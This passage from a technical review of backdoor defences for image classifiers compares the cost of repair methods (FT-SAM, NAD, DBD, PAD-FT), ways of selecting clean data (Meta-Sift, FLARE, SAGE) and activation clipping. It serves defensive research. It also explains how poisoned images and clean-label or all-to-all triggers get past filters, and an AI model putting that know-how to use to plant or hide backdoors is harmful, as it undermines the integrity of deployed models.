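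If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, an ordinary training step takes three. FT-SAM computes the gradient twice, so each step takes six units. A NAD step takes four, three to train the student and one for the teacher's forward pass. Fine-tuning only the last layer takes about one unit per step, because the backward pass stops at that layer.

| Method | Images | Epochs | Units per image and epoch | Total units |
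|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBD | 50,000 | 100, 10 and 190 | 12, 1.8 and 6 | 117,900,000 |
| Retraining | 50,000 | 100 | 3 | 15,000,000 |
| FT-SAM | 2,500 | 100 | 6 | 1,500,000 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2,500 | 100 | 3 | 750,000 |
| Last layer only | 2,500 | 100 | 1 | 250,000 |
| NAD, teacher and student | 2,500 | 10 and 10 | 3 and 4 | 175,000 |
| Last layer only, stored features | 2,500 | 100 | 1, in the first epoch only | About 2,500 |

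Huang and colleagues estimate that the three stages of DBD require roughly 4, 0.6 and 2 times the computation of standard training. They do not specify whether these figures are per epoch, but only that reading makes sense for the second stage, because ten epochs on the last layer could hardly require 60% of the computation of a full 200-epoch run. On that reading, DBD requires as much computation as 786 standard epochs. Their 60% is also well above the third that the simple count gives for training the last layer alone, so the saving in practice may be smaller than the table suggests.

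Storing the features means that tuning the last layer takes very little compute, because the feature extractor has to process each image only once. This works only if the images stay the same in every epoch. PAD-FT also trains on altered copies of the images, and if the alterations change each epoch, it would have to run the extractor again each time. Before tuning, it must also pass all 50,000 training images through the victim model once to select its data, which adds 50,000 units.

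Last-layer tuning reduces computation much less than it reduces the number of weights being trained. In ResNet-18, the last layer turns 512 features into ten scores, so it has 512 × 10 weights and 10 constants, or 5,130 numbers in total. The whole network has about 11 million, and its last convolutional layer alone has 2.4 million (512 filters with 3 × 3 × 512 weights each). Last-layer tuning therefore changes less than 0.05% of the network, but the images still have to pass through the rest, so the computation falls by a factor of three rather than two thousand.

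### Measured run times

Karim and colleagues timed six repair methods on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. NFT took 28.4 seconds and FT-SAM took 98.7. The slowest method, which searches for units that react strongly to small disturbances, took 118.1 seconds. They attribute FT-SAM's slowness to its double gradient. By the count above, this would make FT-SAM twice as slow as NFT on the same data, but it was 3.5 times as slow, so the count is only a rough guide.

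It is still good enough to estimate the run times that these studies did not measure. NFT trained on 500 images for 100 epochs, or 150,000 units, so the card processed about 5,300 units per second. At this speed, last-layer tuning would take about 50 seconds, full fine-tuning under two and a half minutes, retraining about 47 minutes and DBD about six hours. Graphics cards handle large datasets more efficiently than small ones, so retraining and DBD would probably be somewhat faster than this.

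For a small network, any form of fine-tuning takes much less time than retraining. Fine-tuning only the last layer saves perhaps another minute and a half, but the feature extractor may continue to respond to the trigger.

Full fine-tuning needs much more memory for larger models. The weights of ResNet-18 take up about 44 megabytes at four bytes each. Full fine-tuning typically also stores a gradient and a running average for every weight, bringing the total to about 130 megabytes. For a model with a billion weights, the same three sets of numbers need 12 gigabytes, plus memory for the activations. Xu and colleagues say that full fine-tuning is expensive "especially for large models", but they tested PAD-FT only on a small one.

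### Clean images from another source

The 2,500 clean images are usually harder to get than two minutes of computing time. A team could have people check a random sample of the training data. At a poison rate of 5%, a sample of 2,500 contains about 125 poisoned images. If the checkers did as well as the inspectors in *META-SIFT*, they would miss 13 or 14 of these in a dirty-label attack and more than 100 in a clean-label one.

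Another possibility is to use images from somewhere else. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared several substitutes, each as large as 5% of the training set. The reserved images came from CIFAR-10 itself, but the victim model had not trained on them. The others were images with altered brightness, synthetic images from generative models, and photographs from ImageNet reduced to the size of CIFAR-10 images. The results for a patch backdoor were:

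| Clean images | Plain fine-tuning: accuracy | Plain fine-tuning: attack success rate | FT-SAM: accuracy | FT-SAM: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 88.7% | 1.9% | 90.2% | 1.2% |
| Altered brightness | 88.2% | 1.6% | 89.7% | 1.6% |
| Synthetic | 86.2% | 3.2% | 87.8% | 0.8% |
| From ImageNet | 76.4% | 1.7% | 79.7% | 0.8% |

All the substitutes removed the backdoor about equally well, but the model lost more accuracy the less the images resembled its training data. With ImageNet photographs, its accuracy was more than ten points lower than with the reserved images. But the patch is an easy backdoor to remove. Against the blended attack, FT-SAM with ImageNet photographs left an attack success rate of 10.1%.

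Synthetic images did much worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where accuracy after FT-SAM was 15.4%. A defender who wants synthetic images also needs a generator trained on trustworthy pictures of the same kind of object, and such a generator may be as hard to find as the pictures themselves.

To limit the loss, Wei and colleagues adjust the substitute images before fine-tuning. Their technique, Guided Input Calibration, slightly changes each image's pixels until the victim model assigns the correct label more confidently. For ImageNet photographs, this raised the accuracy after FT-SAM from 79.7% to 87.0%, while the attack success rate rose only from 0.8% to 1.3%. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy rose to 39.6%, which is still poor.

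Wei and colleagues also tested clean images from the victim model's own poisoned training set, chosen with perfect knowledge of which images were poisoned. This is the best set a defender could select from that data. It preserved accuracy better than any other source, but was sometimes less effective at removing the backdoor, for example when plain fine-tuning was used against the blended attack. The model already fits these images, so fine-tuning on them changes it little. A self-selected set can therefore fail to repair a model even if every image in it is clean.

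### Which methods are open to which defender

PAD-FT doesn't need a separate clean dataset because it selects its own images from the poisoned data, and it reduces computation by tuning only the last layer. A defender can make these two choices separately. For example, they could use 2,500 selected images for FT-SAM, which would take a few minutes on a network like ResNet-18.

| What the defender holds | Possible method | Main cost or risk |
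|---|---|---|
| The poisoned training data and several hours of computing time | DBD | About eight times the computation of a 100-epoch retraining; 2 to 3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| The victim model and about 2,500 clean images similar to the training data | FT-SAM, or NAD with less computation but weaker results | Obtaining the clean images |
| The victim model and a few clean images per class | NFT | Accuracy of little more than 80% on CIFAR-10 with one image per class |
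| The victim model and clean images from another source | FT-SAM after Guided Input Calibration | Accuracy, especially with many classes |
| The victim model and the poisoned training data, but little computing time | PAD-FT, or full fine-tuning on a self-selected set | Poisoned images in the selection; a backdoor that survives the tuning |
| Only the victim model | Methods that work on the weights without any data | No images with which to restore or check accuracy |
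| Only queries to the model | Rejecting suspicious inputs | The model keeps its backdoor |

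## Selecting probably clean images from the poisoned training set

PAD-FT first passes every training image through the victim model once. It scores each image using the model's output and the image's label, then keeps the lowest-scoring images in each class. Xu and colleagues keep 2,500 images from each dataset, which is 250 per class for CIFAR-10 and 25 per class for CIFAR-100. Activation clipping and fine-tuning then use only these images, so the repair depends on how many of them are poisoned.

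### A score that ranks images by confidence

The score is the symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a second term to the ordinary cross-entropy with the label and the model's output swapped. Let pₖ be the model's probability for class k, and let qₖ be 1 for the class on the label and 0 for all others. Then

score = α · (−Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ) + (1 − α) · (−Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ)

Xu and colleagues set α to 0.5. The first sum reduces to −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label. The second sum contains ln 0 for every class except the one on the label, which would make it infinite. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, therefore replace ln 0 with a negative constant A, for example −4. Since ln 1 is zero, the label's own class adds nothing. The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p, so the reverse term is

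−A(1 − p)

and the whole score is −α ln p − (1 − α)A(1 − p). Both parts fall as p rises:

| Probability of the label | Ordinary term, −ln p | Reverse term with A = −4 | Score with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 2.000 | 1.347 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.400 | 0.253 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.025 |

An image with p = 0.99 therefore ranks ahead of one with p = 0.9, whatever the values of α and A. PAD-FT would select the same images if it sorted them by plain cross-entropy or by the probability of the label.

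The reverse term does make a difference in training, the purpose for which Wang, Ma and colleagues designed it. With plain cross-entropy, the images whose labels the network considers least probable have the most influence on the weights, and many of these labels are wrong. The gradient of the reverse term with respect to the label's logit is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the label, so it almost disappears when p is close to zero. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels changed at random, the combined loss gave an accuracy of 85.3%, compared with 78.7% for plain cross-entropy. For this dataset, Wang, Ma and colleagues gave the reverse term ten times the weight of the ordinary one. Xu and colleagues cite Wang, Ma and colleagues for α = 0.5, which is not one of that paper's main settings, but this does not change the selection because α does not affect the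 order of the images.

Rounding can affect the order, however. In single-precision arithmetic, the computed loss is exactly zero once the label's logit exceeds all the others by about 17. If a well-trained model reaches this margin on many images, they tie for first place, and the sorting routine may take them in file order. Sorting by margin gives nearly the same ranking without the ties.

### Low loss as a sign of clean data, and of poison

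A low score shows only that the model is confident in an image's label, which may be wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that it shows confidence in the correct classification, but in the road-sign example the model gave a stop sign with a yellow square a 98.1% probability of being a speed-limit sign. With the attacker's "speed limit" label, this image would rank ahead of a genuine speed-limit sign that the model recognises with a probability of 90%.

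The assumption that low loss indicates a correct label comes from research on accidental labelling errors. According to earlier studies cited by Wang, Ma and colleagues, networks learn correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later. This makes sense for random errors, because nothing in the image predicts them. In a backdoor attack, however, the trigger predicts the wrong label, and the network can learn this connection very early.

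*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), or ABL, treats unusually low loss as a sign of poison. In the early epochs, it reverses the training step for any example whose loss falls below a threshold, to keep the loss near that threshold. Poisoned examples still tend to reach a low loss because the trigger is easy to learn. ABL then isolates the small percentage of examples with the lowest loss and trains on the rest while raising the loss on the isolated ones. This makes the network unlearn the trigger, even though many poisoned examples remain in the supposedly clean part.

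The loss −ln p has no upper limit, so raising it indefinitely can damage the network. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) describes a version that raises the loss on an isolated example only while the network still predicts the attacker's label.

ABL measures the loss early in training and PAD-FT measures it at the end. The following invented figures show how this can lead to opposite decisions about the same image:

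| Image labelled "aeroplane" | Loss after 5 epochs | Loss after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Cat with the trigger | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Ordinary aeroplane | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Aeroplane from an unusual angle | 1.6 | 0.05 |

After five epochs, the cat image has a clearly lower loss than the other two, so ABL isolates it. By the end of training, the network has learned all three images, and their losses are almost equal. The cat image still has the lowest loss, so PAD-FT selects it first.

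Real poisoned images may not have the lowest loss. A picture of a cat with a trigger and the label "aeroplane" still looks like a cat, which makes the network less confident in that label. An ordinary picture of an aeroplane has no such conflicting features. Whether poisoned images have lower loss than clean ones therefore depends on how strongly the network responds to the trigger. Xu and colleagues planted the poisoned images themselves, so they could have checked this for their own attacks by counting how many were in the selected set, but they report no such figure.

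The closest evidence comes from DBD, which also selects low-loss images as probably clean. It worked only when its feature extractor had been trained without labels, and the backdoor survived when the features came from ordinary supervised training. PAD-FT applies its rule to a victim model whose features also come from supervised training.

Low early loss isn't a reliable sign of poison either. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with patch and warp triggers and measured the attack success rate over the first ten epochs. When all triggered images had the same target class, the rate quickly approached 100%. In all-to-all attacks, where each class has a different target, usually the next class in the list, it stayed below the accuracy on ordinary images. The trigger is no longer a simple shortcut in these attacks, because the network must also recognise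 the original class to give the attacker's answer. In untargeted attacks, which give triggered images random labels, the success rate was close to zero.

### How much poison the selection can contain

At a poison rate of 10%, half of the CIFAR-10 images labelled as the target class are poisoned. If PAD-FT's score were no better than chance within this class, about 125 of the 250 images selected from it would be poisoned, or 5% of all selected images. If the poisoned images had the lowest losses, all 250 would be poisoned, or 10%.

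The expected number under random selection depends on the poison rate:

| Poison rate in the training set | Poisoned images among the 2,500, chosen at random within each class | Share of the selected set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 83 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 125 | 5.0% |
| 20% | 167 | 6.7% |

The worst case is 250 poisoned images in every row, because even at a poison rate of 1% there are 500 to choose from. Without the fixed quota per class, the 2,500 images with the lowest loss in the entire dataset could all be poisoned at a poison rate of 5% or more. The quota protects even better on CIFAR-100, where the target class supplies only 25 images, or 1% of the set. It doesn't limit the number of poisoned images in this way under an all-to-all attack, which poisons every class.

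At a poison rate of 10%, SIG makes the worst case unavoidable because it poisons every image of the target class.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a smaller selection is more likely to be clean, but this is true only if clean images have the lowest losses. If the 5,000 poisoned images rank ahead of the 5,000 clean ones, a selection of 50 images from the target class is just as contaminated as one of 250. When they tested different set sizes, they attributed the poorer results of the largest sets to poisoned images, but they did not count the poisoned images in that test either.

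### What a few poisoned images do to other defences

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng and colleagues deliberately added poisoned or mislabelled images to the supposedly clean sets that five defences use. The results show how little it takes:

| Defence and purpose | Images in the set | Result with a clean set | Poisoned or mislabelled images added | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: finds poisoned images | 100 | Finds 99.95% | 1 | Finds 3.11% |
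| MNTD: recognises backdoored models | 1,000 | Score of 99.92% | 10 | Score of 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse: removes backdoors | 1,000 | Attack success rate 18.83% | 30 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU: removes backdoors | 1,000 | Attack success rate 12.58% | 8 | 81.82% |
| MW-Net: trains despite wrong labels | 100 | Accuracy 91.18% | 20 | 81.84% |

The score for MNTD is the area under the ROC curve, a measure of detection on which guessing gives 50%.

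Neural Cleanse and I-BAU are the most relevant for repairing a model. The test used a patch attack on GTSRB, a set of German road signs in 43 classes, where the attack success rate without a defence was 97.4%. Both methods construct a pattern that works like the trigger, put it on some images from the clean set without changing their labels, and fine-tune the model on them so that it learns to ignore the pattern. A poisoned image in the set has the opposite effect, because it combines the real trigger with the target label. Zeng and colleagues say I-BAU is more sensitive to poisoned images because it puts the pattern on fewer images, so a few poisoned ones can outweigh them.

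Just 0.8% poison was enough to undermine I-BAU. If PAD-FT selected images no better than chance, its selection would contain 5% poison at a poison rate of 10%. The I-BAU figure does not apply directly to PAD-FT, which changes far fewer weights and uses no reconstructed trigger. But PAD-FT's fine-tuning also trains the model to match the labels of the selected images, even when those labels are wrong.

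### Automatic filters and human inspectors

Zeng and colleagues tested five automatic filters as selectors on CIFAR-10. Each filter chose 100 images per class. The table gives the percentage of clean images among the 100 from the target class, with random selection for comparison:

| Filter | Changed labels only | Narcissus | Poison Frogs | Patch with changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 83.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 66.7 |
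| Distance from the class's average picture | 92.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 63.0 |
| Distance from a reconstructed typical picture | 93.3 | 0.0 | 72.7 | 62.0 |
| Spectral filter | 82.7 | 94.0 | 87.0 | 76.0 |
| Early loss | 69.0 | 82.0 | 92.4 | 67.0 |
| Influence on the training loss | 72.0 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 70.3 |

Poison Frogs, a poisoning attack without a trigger, alters correctly labelled images to make the network misclassify one particular test image. The spectral filter keeps the images that stand out least along the direction in which the features vary most. The early-loss filter applies ABL's idea and keeps the images with the highest loss after five epochs. This worked badly when the attacker had only changed labels, because mislabelled images without a trigger also have a high loss.

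Every filter did worse than random selection against at least one of the four attacks. The spectral filter did best against the patch attack, but 24 of the 100 images it selected were poisoned. If this rate held for 250 images from the target class, 60 would be poisoned. They would make up 2.4% of a set of 2,500, three times the share that disabled I-BAU.

People were better at spotting poisoned images when the attack changed the labels. In *META-SIFT*, 48 people inspected 16 poisoned datasets, with three people assigned to each. On average, they caught 91.7% of images that had only a wrong label, and nearly as many of those that also had a trigger.

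This is still not quite enough if half of the target class is poisoned. At their average error rates, the inspectors would approve 10.8% of the poisoned images and about 91% of the clean ones, so roughly one in nine approved images of the target class would be poisoned. A defender who took 250 of these would have about 27 poisoned images, or 1.1% of the full set of 2,500. Checking only the 2,500 images that PAD-FT has already selected is less work, but some poisoned ones would still get through.

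Human inspection was barely better than chance for attacks that leave the labels correct. Zeng and colleagues note that they used only CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, and do not know how resolution or subject matter would change the results.

### Meta-Sift: training on one part and testing on the other

Zeng and colleagues developed Meta-Sift to find a clean set without any verified examples. It uses the fact that a model trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones. In the road-sign example, a network that has never seen the yellow square has a loss of 2.17 on a triggered stop sign labelled "speed limit", compared with 0.02 once it has learned the trigger. A good division of the dataset therefore puts all the poisoned images into the part the model does not train on.

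Let D be the whole dataset, B the part used for training, and L the loss. The search for the best division has two levels:

B* = arg max over B of Σ L(θ*(B), z), summed over the images z in D but not in B

θ*(B) = arg min over θ of Σ L(θ, z), summed over the images z in B

The lower level trains a model with weights θ on the subset B. The upper level searches for the B whose model has the highest loss on the remaining images. B must contain the same number of images from every class and at least half of the dataset. Without a minimum size, the search could raise the total loss by leaving most images out of training.

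Solving this exactly would mean training a new model for every possible division. Meta-Sift instead gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly it belongs to the training part. A small extra network with 100 hidden units computes this weight from the image's loss.

The method first trains a classifier on all the images for one epoch. In a second and final pass through the data, it takes a trial training step on each batch using the current image weights and measures how the loss changes. It then adjusts the small network so that images with a high loss receive less weight, and repeats the training step with the new image weights.

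Meta-Sift runs this process five times from different random starting points. Each model weights its own randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images. The method then averages the five weights for each image and selects the images with the highest averages in each class. On CIFAR-10, this took about 500 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. PAD-FT's single pass would take perhaps ten seconds on a newer card.

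Zeng and colleagues, who developed Meta-Sift, report that its selections of 1,000 images contained no poisoned images. This held for twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and for the attacks they tested on a dataset of faces, GTSRB and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Independent re-tests come up later. On GTSRB with the patch attack, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate to 10.7% when it used images selected by Meta-Sift, but only to 96.6% when it used images drawn at random from the poisoned data.

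Precision depends on how many images are selected. In a CIFAR-10 test with a patch trigger at a 5% poison rate, the largest selection without poison had 5,170 images. This fell to 1,550 with one model instead of five, and to 280 without the random alterations. On GTSRB, precision against Narcissus stayed high for selections of up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. A clean-label attack weakens the method's basic idea, because a model trained on clean data may classify a slightly altered bird correctly and have a low loss on it.

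Meta-Sift also assumes that less than half of each class is poisoned. It still selected only clean images when 40% of the target class was poisoned, but at 50% it failed under all twelve attacks. With the patch, about 27 of 100 images selected from the target class were poisoned, 54% as many as in a random selection. In PAD-FT's tests at a poison rate of 10%, half of the target class is poisoned, so Meta-Sift's perfect record does not extend to them.

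Zeng and colleagues tried to defeat their own method, Meta-Sift, by adding noise to the poisoned images so that a clean model would give them a low loss. The average loss fell from 5.1 to 0.0015, but Meta-Sift still selected no poisoned images. However, the noise also made two of the three attacks mostly ineffective, so only the patch attack, whose success rate remained at 89%, was a serious test.

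### FLARE: unusual activations in every layer

FLARE also works without verified examples. According to Hou and colleagues, the layer in which poisoned images differ most from clean ones depends on the attack. In their patch attack with a different target for each class, the two groups separated clearly in some early and middle layers but not in deeper ones. Filters that examine only the last layer before the output can miss such differences.

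FLARE passes each training image through a model trained on the poisoned data. For each filter in each layer, it records how unusual the image's most extreme activation, high or low, is for that filter. This gives each image a long list of numbers, one per filter, which FLARE compresses before dividing the images into two clusters.

To decide which cluster is poisoned, FLARE gradually raises the density it requires of a cluster. A group of clean images soon breaks up into smaller groups, whereas images with the same trigger tend to stay together. FLARE therefore treats the cluster that stays intact over the larger range of densities as poisoned. If the clean images are too scattered from the start, it leaves out the last few layers, which separate the classes most strongly.

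Hou and colleagues tested FLARE on 22 attacks, including all-to-all and untargeted ones. FLARE clusters the whole dataset at once, so poisoned images that make up half of the target class may still be only 10% of the data being clustered. This could be an advantage over filters that work within each class. Triggers that vary from image to image should be harder to find, because poisoned images need shared features to form a tight cluster. Abbasi and colleagues describe such triggers as a general weakness of older data filters.

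FLARE can remove far too much data. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with four clean-label backdoors, each of which poisoned 10% of the target class. After filtering and retraining, the attack success rate was at most 10.2%, but accuracy was only 46% to 55%. A defender who wants a small selection of clean images, rather than a dataset for retraining, could accept losing thousands of clean images as long as 250 remained in every class. Han and colleagues did not test FLARE for this purpose.

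### SAGE: a few examples with a known status

SAGE needs some verified examples, though far fewer than most methods that use a clean reference set. On CIFAR-10, the standard number is 22, made up of two clean images from each class and two images known to be poisoned.

The method also needs a separate dataset on which to train a feature extractor. Han and colleagues use CIFAR-100 for this. The extractor learns to give images of the same class similar features, and training it takes about half an hour. SAGE then compares every suspect image i with the verified images j:

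gᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ) · yⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two images' features, yⱼ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how much more weight the closest examples get. SAGE removes the image if the resulting weighted share of poisoned examples is at least 0.5.

Suppose that τ is 13, close to one of the values Han and colleagues report, and that an image has a similarity of 0.5 to all 20 clean examples. If its similarity to both poisoned examples is 0.8, each poisoned example counts about 49 times as much as a clean one. The result is 0.83, and SAGE removes the image. If its similarity to both poisoned examples is 0.6 instead, the result is 0.27, and SAGE keeps the image.

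Han and colleagues removed the suspicious images and retrained. Narcissus uses a computed pattern, while the three "Wicked" attacks use familiar triggers but choose carefully which images of the target class to poison:

| Clean-label attack | Attack success rate without defence | SAGE: accuracy | SAGE: attack success rate | FLARE: accuracy | FLARE: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 92.8% | 13.1% | 53.6% | 4.5% |
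| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 94.9% | 27.2% | 55.1% | 7.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 94.7% | 46.2% | 45.9% | 10.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 94.0% | 34.0% | 49.4% | 7.2% |

SAGE preserved accuracy well, but the backdoor still worked 46% of the time. It did better against three attacks without a trigger, where it found more than 480 of 500 poisoned images. Han and colleagues did not test attacks that change labels, including the three in PAD-FT's experiments.

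They also compared SAGE with Meta-Sift on the attacks without a trigger, using Meta-Sift to discard the 1,000 images with the lowest weights. This removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images. The result is consistent with the claim of 100% precision, because the images with the highest weights can all be clean even if the poisoned ones do not have the lowest weights.

The two poisoned examples are the hardest to obtain for a defender who starts with no verified examples. In a dirty-label attack at a poison rate of 5%, a random sample of 40 images contains two poisoned ones on average, and a careful person might spot their wrong labels. In the clean-label attacks for which Han and colleagues built SAGE, people usually miss the poisoned images, so the defender needs another source of them, such as a forensic investigation. SAGE also relies on the verified labels being correct, and Han and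 colleagues did not measure the effect of a poisoned image among the clean examples.

### Choosing a method and a set size

PAD-FT's later steps need a set of images but do not depend on how the defender selected them, so its selection score is easy to replace.

| Method | Verified examples | Additional work on CIFAR-10 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-FT's score | None | One pass through the victim model | Poisoned images may have the lowest loss |
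| Early loss | None | Five epochs of new training | Mislabelled images and triggers that the network learns slowly |
| Meta-Sift | None | About 500 seconds | A class that is at least half poisoned; large selections |
| FLARE | None | One pass and a cluster analysis | Removal of many clean images |
| SAGE | About 22, two of them poisoned | About 30 minutes to train the extractor and 4 to apply it | Finding the poisoned examples |

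Meta-Sift has the best published precision for a defender without verified examples, and the extra eight minutes it takes are short compared with retraining. It needs more memory than PAD-FT's score because it keeps several models and altered copies of the data. The defender should not rely on it alone if the suspected poison rate is 10% or more.

The defender could also combine early and final loss by training a fresh network for five epochs, excluding the images in each class with unusually low loss, and applying PAD-FT's score to the rest. This would remove triggered images that the network learns quickly while still avoiding obvious labelling errors. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues tested this combination, and the defender would have to guess how many images to exclude.

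Selecting 1,000 images is a reasonable starting point. Zeng and colleagues found that most defences need no more than this, and with Meta-Sift it leaves a larger safety margin than selecting 2,500. With PAD-FT's score, selecting fewer images does not guarantee a larger margin. The images with the lowest loss are also the easiest, so a very small set may represent a class poorly and leave the model little to learn from.

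### Warning signs in the selected images

The defender can inspect the selected images before using them. In a dirty-label attack, this is much better at revealing that a class is poisoned than at removing the poisoned images. At the error rates in *META-SIFT*, an inspector would flag about 23 of 250 images from a completely clean class. If 125 of the 250 images from a target class were poisoned, the inspector would flag about 123. With 25 poisoned images, the number would be about 43, still enough to justify a closer look. With ten, it would be about 31, which could easily be chance.

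The flagged images may also share a feature. For example, several different animals labelled "aeroplane" with the same coloured square in one corner would be strong evidence of a patch attack. Averaging the selected images of each class can make a fixed patch or overlay visible, because the differences between the images blur while the trigger stays in place. Averaging will not reveal a warp, which adds no pattern of its own.

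If the 250 selected images in one class have much lower losses than those in every other class, the model may have learned a shortcut for that class. The class may also just be easy to learn. Wang, Ma and colleagues found large differences between the classes of CIFAR-10 even when the labels were correct. The defender can therefore check whether the same images already had unusually low losses after a few epochs.

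Comparing the selections of two methods can also reveal suspicious classes. If PAD-FT's score and Meta-Sift agree reasonably well in nine classes but select almost entirely different images in the tenth, the defender should examine that class by hand. Agreement is weaker evidence that the images are clean, because both methods can select the same poisoned images, especially in a clean-label attack, where the images and labels look right.

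## Clipping abnormally large activations

PAD-FT's second step caps the activations inside the victim model. Xu and colleagues took this step from MM-BM, a repair method that Wang and colleagues developed alongside their backdoor detector, MM-BD.

Both methods assume that a network overfits the trigger. According to Wang and colleagues, training on a pattern that recurs in every poisoned image produces abnormally large activations in some units. These activations raise the target class's logit and lower the others, which gives the target class an unusually large margin.

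They illustrated this with points on a plane, divided into three classes of 500 training points each. They added 10 backdoor points for one network and 100 for another. Both networks classified about 91% of ordinary test points correctly and assigned 92% and 99% of the backdoor test points, respectively, to the target class. The target class's maximum margin on the plane was far larger than that of either other class, and the difference was clearer with 100 backdoor points.

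*UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an independent study, examined one clean ResNet-18 network and eleven backdoored by different attacks. In the 12th layer of each network, it selected the 1% of units that mattered most for triggered images and recorded their activations for 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. In all eleven backdoored networks, triggered images produced much larger activations than clean ones. In the clean network, the activations for the two groups of images overlapped. *UNIT* had selected that network's units in the same way, so the selection alone does not explain the difference.

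### The margin of the trigger alone

Wang and colleagues support their assumption with a short calculation for a linear classifier, whose logit for class c is w_c · x. Suppose that the classifier assigns every training image to its labelled class with a margin of at least τ. For a clean image x from class s, this means

w_s · x − w_t · x ≥ τ

where t is the target class. The attacker adds the trigger v to the image and changes the label to t. The poisoned image must also have a margin of at least τ:

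w_t · (x + v) − w_s · (x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines removes x:

w_t · v − w_s · v ≥ 2τ

The trigger alone must therefore raise the target class's logit relative to the original class's by at least 2τ. The first τ cancels the original class's lead, and the second gives the target class the required margin. In the road-sign example, "stop" has a margin of 2 on the plain stop sign and "speed limit" has a margin of 4 with the yellow square, so τ is the smaller value, 2. The yellow square shifts the difference between the two logits by 6, more than the required 4.

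The calculation assumes a linear model, a trigger added to the pixels, and a large enough margin on every training image. It also compares the target class with only one other class. The trigger is certain to favour the target class over all the others by 2τ only if the attacker poisons images from each of those other classes.

Even then, 2τ is only a minimum, and a clean image can have a much larger margin than τ. The calculation makes a large margin for the target class plausible, but it doesn't prove that this margin is the largest. It also doesn't prove that any single activation is abnormal, because many small changes can add up to 2τ.

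### What clipping does to one unit

Activation clipping replaces an activation a with

min(a, z)

where z is the unit's bound. Values up to z stay the same, and larger ones become z. For example, take a unit with a bound of 2.5 and a weight of 0.8 to the target logit:

| Image | Activation | Contribution to the target logit | After clipping | After removing the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 9.5 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
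| Ordinary | 1.8 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0 |
| Ordinary, with a strong response | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0 |

Clipping lowers the target logit of the triggered image by 5.6. If the target class was ahead by 4 and the other logits stay the same, clipping puts it 1.6 behind, and the attack fails. Clipping leaves the first ordinary image's contribution unchanged and lowers the second's by 0.4.

The last column shows the effect of pruning, an older type of repair that removes suspicious units. Pruning eliminates the trigger's contribution through those units, but also that of ordinary images. Cheng and colleagues argue that recent attacks exploit this by placing the backdoor in units that the network also needs for ordinary images. A defender then cannot prune away the backdoor without losing accuracy. Clipping allows a compromise if the trigger produces larger activations than ordinary images do.

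### MM-BM: finding the bounds

The defender doesn't know which units the trigger uses, so MM-BM looks for low bounds everywhere that still let the model work on clean images. All the positions in a convolutional filter's output share one bound. Let g_c(x) be the victim model's logit for class c, and ḡ_c(x; Z) the logit after clipping with the set of bounds Z. For N clean images and K classes, MM-BM minimises

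L(Z) = (1 / NK) Σₓ Σ_c (ḡ_c(x; Z) − g_c(x))² + λ Σₗ ‖zₗ‖₂

The first part measures how much clipping changes the logits of the clean images. The second adds up the sizes of the bound vectors zₗ, one for each clipped layer, and λ determines how strongly the method lowers the bounds.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set all bounds so high that they clip nothing, for example to 100, and λ to a small value such as 0.1.
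2. Change the bounds by one step of gradient descent on L.
3. Measure the clipped model's accuracy on the clean images. If it is at least 95%, multiply λ by a factor greater than one. Otherwise, divide λ by the same factor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the lowest bounds that meet the accuracy requirement.

An image can influence a bound through the first part of the loss only if its activation exceeds the bound. While a bound lies above all the clean activations, only the penalty acts on it, lowering it. Once the bound starts to clip clean activations, the logits of those images change, and the error pushes it back up. In the road-sign example, feature B is zero in all clean images, so its bound can fall to zero without changing any of their logits. A bound of zero would return the margin of "speed limit" on the triggered stop sign from +4 to −2.

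Wang and colleagues use the original logits as targets because training on the labels could raise the logit of the labelled class further and worsen the overfitting. Ten logits per image also contain more information than one label. But the original logits are suitable targets only if the backdoor has not changed them for clean images. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023), by three of the MM-BD researchers, explains that they are the wrong targets when uneven class sizes or excessive training cause the overfitting. The overfitting then affects the logits of clean images too, so the three researchers replace the first part of the loss with the cross-entropy.

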